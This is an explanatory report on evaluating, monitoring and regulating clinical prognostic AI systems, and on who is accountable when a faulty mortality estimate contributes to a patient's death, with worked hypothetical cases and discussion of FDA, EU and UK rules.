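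Instead of repeating the whole trial after every update, a hospital can run the new version silently beside the old one on the same patients, as researchers did with the two versions of Epic's sepsis model. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, the old version flags 135 and the new one flags 130, with 110 in common. The change would affect 45 patients, of whom 25 would lose an alert and 20 would gain one. Doctors could review those 45 records closely, bearing in mind that the old version's alerts may already have changed the outcomes of the 25 patients who would lose them.

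A new trial is more important when the use changes. Evidence that a score helps staff start conversations does not justify using it to decide who goes to intensive care, even if the model is unchanged.

Another option is to test the system together with its rules for updating. Half the wards would use whatever version is current, and a new version would go live only after passing agreed tests. The result would apply to the system and its updates as a whole, though a good average could hide one bad version. Every stored prediction should therefore include the version number.

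Balcarcel and colleagues note that there is little guidance on how to update a system, and that frequent updates can introduce new biases if nobody evaluates them carefully.

### When less than a trial may be enough

Requiring a trial for every system could also harm patients. A trial can take years, and few health systems could enrol 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect. Meanwhile, doctors would keep relying on their own prognoses, which miss many imminent deaths and have never had to pass a trial.

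The adjusted results of the New Jersey evaluation of automatic calls to rapid response teams correspond to about 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk stays. If a health system with 2,000 such stays a year waited three years for a trial, it would have about 200 deaths that the alerts could have prevented. Even if there were only a one-in-four chance that the benefit was real, and the alerts otherwise made no difference, waiting would lead to 50 preventable deaths on average.

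This is a serious argument, but it depends on the alerts being harmless if they don't work, and they could take the team away from patients who need it more. The estimate of 33 deaths comes from comparing periods before and after the launch, which is the kind of result that a trial might not confirm. In REVEAL-HF, giving clinicians a mortality estimate was a reasonable idea, but it made no detectable difference.

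It seems reasonable to accept less than a trial when good evidence already supports the action, a mistaken alert does little harm, and staff can easily reverse what they have done. If trials have shown that palliative care helps people with advanced cancer, a system that only offers them an extra visit mainly has to find the right people, and a silent evaluation can show whether it does. A system that leads doctors to withhold intensive care or ECMO should face a much stricter test, because patients can't get the lost treatment back and their deaths may make the prognosis look correct.

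Hospitals can also get much of the value of a trial at little extra cost by randomly choosing the order in which wards start using a system. Few hospitals can launch on every ward in the same week, and the wards still waiting provide a fair comparison.

Researchers can also use past records to estimate how patients would have fared if staff had followed the system's advice, as *AI as an intervention* recommends. This costs little and can rule out poor systems before a trial, but hidden differences between treated and untreated patients can distort the estimate.

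### Monitoring after launch

A system that worked at launch can stop working without anyone noticing. The table uses invented figures to show what a hospital could track for the man's palliative care list.

| What to track | Warning sign | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Lactate missing for 30% of patients, up from 10% | New laboratory software or a new testing policy |
| Alert rate | 60 alerts in a week, up from 34 | Sicker patients or a change in how staff record data |
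| Overrides | One ward dismisses nearly all its alerts | The model does badly there, or staff no longer read them |
| Treatment | Fewer flagged patients go to intensive care | Patients are declining it, or doctors are giving up too early |
| Patient outcomes | More flagged patients die than expected | Sicker patients, a poorly calibrated model or harmful decisions |

Staff can detect problems soonest by monitoring the inputs and alert rates, because software can check these every day, while a 30-day outcome takes a month to arrive. Staff also need to know how much variation is normal. If the system usually flags 13.5% of patients and the hospital admits 250 a week, staff should expect about 34 alerts a week on average, and between 23 and 44 in most weeks. They would therefore need to act if there were 60 alerts in a week, but not if there were 40. The hospital should also check each measure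 by ward and patient group, because the overall figures can hide a problem on one ward.

Outcomes are the hardest to interpret, because the system may have changed them. As van Amsterdam and colleagues warn, a hospital that looks only at accuracy may withdraw a helpful system or keep a harmful one. The best remedy is a held-out group, a small random share of patients or wards for whom the system makes predictions but doesn't show them. Comparing other patients or wards with this group shows the effect of the alerts. Analysts can also use the group's outcomes, which the alerts haven't influenced, to check calibration and retrain the model.

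One hospital's held-out group is usually too small to detect anything but a large effect. Suppose a hospital flags 1,000 patients a year, hides the alert for 100 of them, and 30% of flagged patients die. It could reliably detect only a difference in mortality of about 14 percentage points or more. Ten such hospitals could detect a difference of about four points if they pooled their results.

Withholding an alert for some patients is also hard to justify once a trial has shown that the alert saves lives. The hospital could then compare patients just above and just below the risk threshold. If the threshold for a list is 25%, a patient with a 26% risk is on it and one with a 24% risk isn't, though they are otherwise much alike. If patients just above the threshold have clearly better symptom control than those just below, the list is probably the reason. This method withholds no usual care,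 but it shows the effect only for patients near the threshold.

### What the reporting standards cover

TRIPOD+AI, one of several checklists that help readers judge these studies, applies to papers that develop or test a prediction model. Researchers who follow it describe their patients, data, outcome, sample size and handling of missing values, and report how well the model performs, including in relevant groups of patients. The checklist doesn't set a minimum standard of performance. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that it also doesn't require researchers to report how predictions and the treatments that follow from them might affect the model's performance after launch.

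People who assess such studies can use PROBAST+AI, a set of questions about the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. The answers help them decide whether the results could be biased and whether they apply to the patients in question. A good rating means that the reported accuracy is believable, but not that using the model will help anyone.

DECIDE-AI covers early live evaluation. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* describes it as guidance on reporting early clinical performance, safety and human factors, such as how staff use the system. A study can meet every DECIDE-AI item and still be far too small to show a benefit. Researchers following CONSORT-AI, which covers randomised trials, should specify the AI system, the data it needs, how staff interact with it and how they handle its errors. The Kenyan trial followed CONSORT-AI.

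These are mostly standards for describing or appraising a study, so a hospital can't treat meeting them as approval to use a system. They also give little guidance on monitoring a system over several years.

### How many hospitals check their models

The best national figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), which uses a 2024 survey of American hospitals. Its percentages cover only hospitals that used predictive AI.

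| Type of check | All or most models | At least some models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 79% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models rose in a year from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. Still, about four in ten hospitals did not report monitoring most of their models after launch. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report local checks. They may need these checks the most, since their patients may differ from those in the large hospitals that supply much of the data used to build models.

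The survey doesn't show how good the checks were. A hospital that calculated one AUC and another that ran a six-month silent evaluation could both have reported checking accuracy. The chief information officer usually answered the survey, and may not know what each department does. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

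In an industry survey, 93% of health systems used AI, but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it (Pennic, 2026, *CCM and KLAS Research Report*). Since June 2026, American hospitals have been able to apply for a certification in responsible AI use from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. The certification's standards include monitoring and validation, but it is voluntary (HIT Consultant, 2026).

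In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 74% of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Several groups may catch more problems than one, but each may assume that another is watching the alert rate.

ECRI, a non-profit organisation, is looking for American hospitals to help it develop a way to evaluate AI devices after launch. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker of ECRI advises hospitals to decide, when they buy a device, how they would notice that it was failing and who may switch it off. The person who may switch off the palliative care list needs to be able to do so on a Sunday night, and the ward then needs another way to find patients like the 74-year-old man on Monday morning.

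## Who is accountable when AI advice contributes to harm

Switching off a faulty system does not help the patients it has already affected. Suppose a 58-year-old woman with lymphoma, a blood cancer, develops pneumonia and will soon need a ventilator. A prognostic system estimates that she has an 8% chance of leaving hospital alive if she goes to intensive care. The intensive care doctor would have guessed 20%, but the hospital's guideline advises against admitting patients whose chance is below 10%. After a short discussion with the ward team, he decides not to admit her, and she dies the next day.

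Nine months later, another hospital publishes its results for patients who had taken the same new lymphoma drug. Of 100 who went to intensive care with pneumonia, 30 survived. The model had been trained on data from patients treated before the drug existed, so its survival estimates were too low for the whole group.

The question of who was responsible for her death can mean four things. Causal responsibility covers whatever contributed to it, which includes the pneumonia and perhaps the doctor's decision, the hospital's guideline and the developer's old data. Professional duty is what a competent person should have done with the information available at the time, so the doctor may have done his duty even though his patient died.

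To hold someone legally liable, English courts usually require proof that carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a doctor's delay had cut a man's estimated chance of surviving lymphoma from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two because his chance had been below one half even before the delay. By that reasoning, the woman's family would probably lose a claim for compensation, because she had only a 30% chance of surviving with intensive care. If the hospital had turned away 100 patients like her, about 30 would have died unnecessarily, but no family could prove that their relative was one of them. Some American states allow claims for a lost chance.

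Accountability means having to explain what happened and fix what can still be fixed, whether or not anyone was careless. When a faulty AI estimate contributes to harm, the hospital owes the patient's family an explanation and has to look for other patients whose estimates have the same fault, even if no court would award damages.

### Whether the doctor should answer for it

When AI only assists, most legal experts hold the human professional responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. The reasoning is that the clinician makes the decision, can review the basis of the advice, and has time to do so.

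The intensive care doctor made the decision, but within limits others had set. The hospital chose the 10% cut-off, and he would have had to justify departing from it. The law also limits what doctors may decide alone. Prince and colleagues report that Texas lets doctors withdraw treatment they consider futile after consulting an ethics committee. In Canada, doctors may not withdraw potentially life-sustaining treatment on their own authority, and an independent board or the person deciding for the patient makes the final decision. Defenders of the usual view can reply that a guideline is only advice, and that this doctor had a reason to depart from it because he put the patient's chances at 20%, above the cut-off.

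The second premise is weaker. The American health research agency AHRQ notes that clinicians have to watch for AI errors, often without knowing much about how the system reached its conclusion. The fault here lay in the records used to build the model, so all the woman's data could have been correct. If the developer hadn't disclosed how old those records were, the doctor couldn't have known about the fault. If the screen listed the model's inputs and the new drug wasn't among them, he has less of an excuse, since he knew she was taking it and could have asked whether it mattered.

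He also had very little time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejects the third premise for urgent decisions. In its guidance on decision support, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency considers a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of a recommendation. Even clinicians who have time often accept wrong advice, as the experiments with planted errors showed.

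One answer is that the team could have admitted and treated the woman for two or three days, then reconsidered. A hospital with no free beds can't always do this, but in that case the shortage is part of the reason for refusing her. Prince and colleagues note that doctors sometimes tell patients a treatment is futile when the real obstacle is its cost or the resources it needs.

If the premises are false, the doctor may take the blame for a fault they couldn't see. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected doctors to take the blame when an AI system errs: "ultimately, it's still going to be the doctor".

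Still, the woman's family needs one identifiable person who knew her case and can explain why she didn't go to intensive care. Otherwise the hospital may send them to the software company, which sends them back. This is a good reason for the doctor to explain the decision, but it doesn't mean he should pay for a flaw in the training data or lose his licence over it. He can answer for what he knew and did, while the hospital handles the inquiry, the compensation and the dispute with the developer. In England, the NHS already pays most negligence claims against its hospital doctors.

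### What the developer and the hospital owe

The developer chose the training records, decided what the system was for and was best placed to know where the system would fail. It could have given the dates of its data and warned that estimates might be too low for patients on newer treatments, even though treatments change after any model is finished and no company can rebuild its model for every new drug.

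An AI system's stated purpose affects how responsible its developer is for harm. If the developer sold the system for planning conversations and the hospital used it to refuse intensive care, the hospital is more responsible. A developer that knows its customers are using the score this way has a weaker defence, because it could warn them or stop supplying the system.

On known limits, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the inputs, the data behind the model and the results of validation, including groups in which performance is untested or highly variable. It also recommends that the output show when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. The FDA gives the example of software trained on 100,000 mammography cases from ten sites, which falls short partly because the clinician can't see how those cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity.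 By this standard, "validated on 100,000 patients" would have been too little information for the woman's doctor. The FDA also advises putting the most relevant facts first, which matters because a tired doctor won't read a long document at two in the morning. In this case, a single line giving the last year of the data might have been enough.

The hospital chose the system, wrote the 10% rule and decided how many doctors were on duty that night. If one doctor was covering two units, the hospital shares responsibility for his failure to question the estimate. It was also the only party that could test the model on its own patients. A small hospital may be unable to test a system because it has no analysts or because the supplier won't let it inspect the model, but it can still restrict the system to uses in which mistakes are easy to reverse.

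Ordinary monitoring would not have caught this error, because the hospital's rule kept patients like the woman out of intensive care and their deaths matched the model's low survival estimates. If 20 such patients had been admitted, the model would have predicted one or two survivors, and about six would have lived. If the model were right, six or more would survive by chance less than once in 200 times, so the hospital would have had good reason to investigate. Before adopting such a rule, the hospital needed a plan for detecting errors that the rule would hide, such as comparing its results with those of hospitals that admit these patients.

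### When US law treats a prognosis as a medical device

American law exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device only if it passes four tests:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood pressure reading.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
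4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on it.

The argument for holding clinicians answerable is that they can review the basis for the software's advice, and the fourth test makes this a condition for exempting software. But the test concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, so a product might pass even if clinicians hardly ever check its advice. The FDA adds only that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for the advice in practice.

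The FDA revised its reading of these tests in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January. It generally considers software that gives one specific output or directive to fail the third test, but it now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. In its examples, the FDA also applies this policy to some risk scores.

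| Prediction | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Future heart and circulatory events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
| The same events within 24 hours | Regulates as a device |
| Death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning | Doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
| Death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Regulates as a device |
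| An alert for sepsis, or for deterioration based on hourly pulse and oxygen readings | Regulates as a device |

The 74-year-old man's estimate resembles the transplant example because it serves care planning and uses routine tests, but it covers a shorter period, 30 days, so the comparison isn't certain. The woman's estimate informed an immediate decision about intensive care, and software intended for that would probably be a device. If the developer had intended the software only for care planning, it might have avoided regulation, and then no regulator would have examined the use that harmed her.

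Lawyers and researchers disagree about how much has changed. Handler says the guidance loosens regulation and shifts more responsibility for safety to developers and health systems. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that many existing policies remain and that there is no fundamental deregulatory shift. For prognosis, the guidance, which is non-binding, is more lenient towards some long-term scores but still covers urgent alerts. The National Law Review notes that the FDA hasn't explained how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. This is a particular problem for a figure like 8%, which becomes a recommendation only when a hospital attaches a cut-off to it.

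### The rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it. Most AI devices need such an assessment, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Developers of these high-risk devices will have to meet requirements on data quality, risk management, logging, human oversight and monitoring after sale.

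These requirements don't apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This could discourage developers from rebuilding old models, including ones like the woman's that badly need newer data. Hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the original duty to ensure that understanding was stronger.

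Device law applies in the meantime. It puts software in the highest risk class if the decisions the software informs could cause death. From 2028 developers will have to comply with both device law and the AI Act, except where the European Commission finds that device law already gives equal protection and limits the overlapping AI Act duties.

That arrangement may not last. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed a reform of device law that would, as Taylor Wessing explains, leave the AI Act only a limited role for medical devices. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal when it voted on 3 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote later in December, as Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*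 (2026) reports. The German association TÜV-Verband, whose members include companies that carry out independent checks and would lose work under the reform, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such checks could create new risks for patients.

The EU is also changing its compensation rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised product liability directive, which covers software. A patient harmed by a defective system can then claim compensation from its developer without proving carelessness, and in technically complex cases a court may presume that the system was defective. The directive covers only products that reach the market after that date, and it would not help patients harmed because a hospital misused a sound model.

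The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, where the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software with a medical purpose. Northern Ireland follows EU device law. NHS safety standards have required both the developer of health software and the organisation that installs it to identify hazards and document how they control them. In the woman's case, the developer should have documented the age of the data, and the hospital should have documented the danger of using a cut-off for intensive care.

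### Discrimination and what patients must be told

The model was wrong about people taking a particular drug. If it had been wrong about disabled people, the hospital might also have broken discrimination law. Suppose doctors had often refused intensive care to people with severe learning disabilities. More of them would have died, and a model trained on those records would predict poor survival for the next such patient. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a rule that puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the hospital can justify it. A 2024 American rule under the Affordable Care Act required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Other inputs, such as a care home address, can also indicate a disability, so checking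 whether disability is on the list of inputs isn't enough.

To check outcomes for such groups, a hospital needs sensitive data about its patients. The EU's July 2026 regulation allows hospitals and other users of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Previously, only the systems' developers had this permission.

Health workers and organisations have a legal duty to tell patients about AI only in some places and for some uses. The AI Act will require organisations to inform people about high-risk systems used for a list of sensitive purposes, which doesn't cover medical devices in general. The list includes emergency patient triage, so it might cover the woman's estimate but probably not the man's palliative care list. Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in their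 care. California's 2024 law covers only clinical messages that generative AI wrote and no licensed professional has reviewed.

A general notice about AI would have helped the woman little. The UK Supreme Court's decision in Montgomery v Lanarkshire (2015) requires doctors to take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. The important facts for her were that intensive care was possible and that the doctor and the software disagreed about her chances.

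### How jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI

Negligence law usually compares a doctor's conduct with customary practice, but Sánchez points out that AI use is still too uneven to be customary. For now, doctors may be liable for the error if they follow wrong AI advice, or for disregarding available information if they reject correct advice. If AI becomes standard, doctors could also face claims for not using it.

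American experiments suggest that doctors take a greater legal risk by rejecting AI advice than by following it. In 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 adults one of four versions of a story in which a doctor's treatment decision harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor less harshly for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not similarly soften their judgment.

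Bernstein and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment about diagnosis. A radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and 73% of participants sided with the patient if an AI had detected it, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the American pattern extends to legal systems in which court-appointed experts determine liability. An expert might know more than a juror about how often medical AI is wrong. Participants in these experiments also read short written scenarios, whereas a real jury hears witnesses and debates the case.

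If jurors react this way, a doctor with a good reason to reject an estimate also has a personal reason to follow it. Suppose the intensive care doctor had trusted his own figure of 20%, and the woman had died after two weeks on a ventilator. Her family might have asked why he ignored the software and prolonged her suffering. He followed the software instead, and her death seemed to confirm its estimate and would probably never have led to a claim. Legal worries may already affect how doctors use AI. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* reports that, without adequate legislation, doctors prefer to use AI to confirm their work, which limits how much it can improve their decisions.

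NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol that Sánchez cites. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, has received referrals about misuse of AI. These are still allegations, so they don't show how a court would divide liability between a doctor, a hospital and a developer.

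### What a usable record contains

Nobody can investigate the woman's death properly without knowing what the doctor saw that night. The table uses invented entries to show what the hospital should have recorded.

| Item | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | "Version 3.2, data to 2021" | Which other patients had estimates from the same model |
| Inputs | "Lymphoma, oxygen level, blood tests from 01:30; no field for current cancer drugs" | Whether the data were wrong, late or incomplete |
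| Output shown | "8% survival with intensive care; no range displayed" | What was on the screen, as opposed to a later recalculation |
| Who saw it | "Intensive care doctor, 02:10; ward doctor, 02:15" | Whether anyone who knew about the new drug, such as her lymphoma specialist, could have objected |
| Decision | "Not for intensive care" | Who decided, when, and whether anyone reviewed it |
| Reason | "My estimate 20%; accepted the model's because of the 10% guideline; one bed free" | How much the model, the guideline and the shortage of beds each mattered |

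The software can save the first four items automatically, so the doctor has to write only the decision and the reason. The doctor should write both before the outcome is known, because hindsight makes almost any decision look obviously right or wrong. According to Sánchez, Sokol's article recommends that clinicians be able to justify accepting or rejecting advice on grounds other than that the system produced it. Neither "AI score low" nor a ticked box confirming that the doctor had reviewed the output would meet that standard.

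Doctors may worry that a recorded disagreement with the system will count against them in court, and it might. But a sound reason for overriding the system is much harder to prove years later if the doctor never wrote it down. The hospital should record agreement just as carefully, since in this case the mistake was following the advice.

The AI Act will require hospitals to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Six months would have been too short here, because the error came to light after nine. In England, patients or their families usually have three years to bring a claim, so it makes sense to keep these entries as long as the rest of the medical record. The hospital could then search them for every lymphoma patient who was taking the new drug and had an estimate from version 3.2, including any who are still alive and have a note in their charts advising against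 intensive care.
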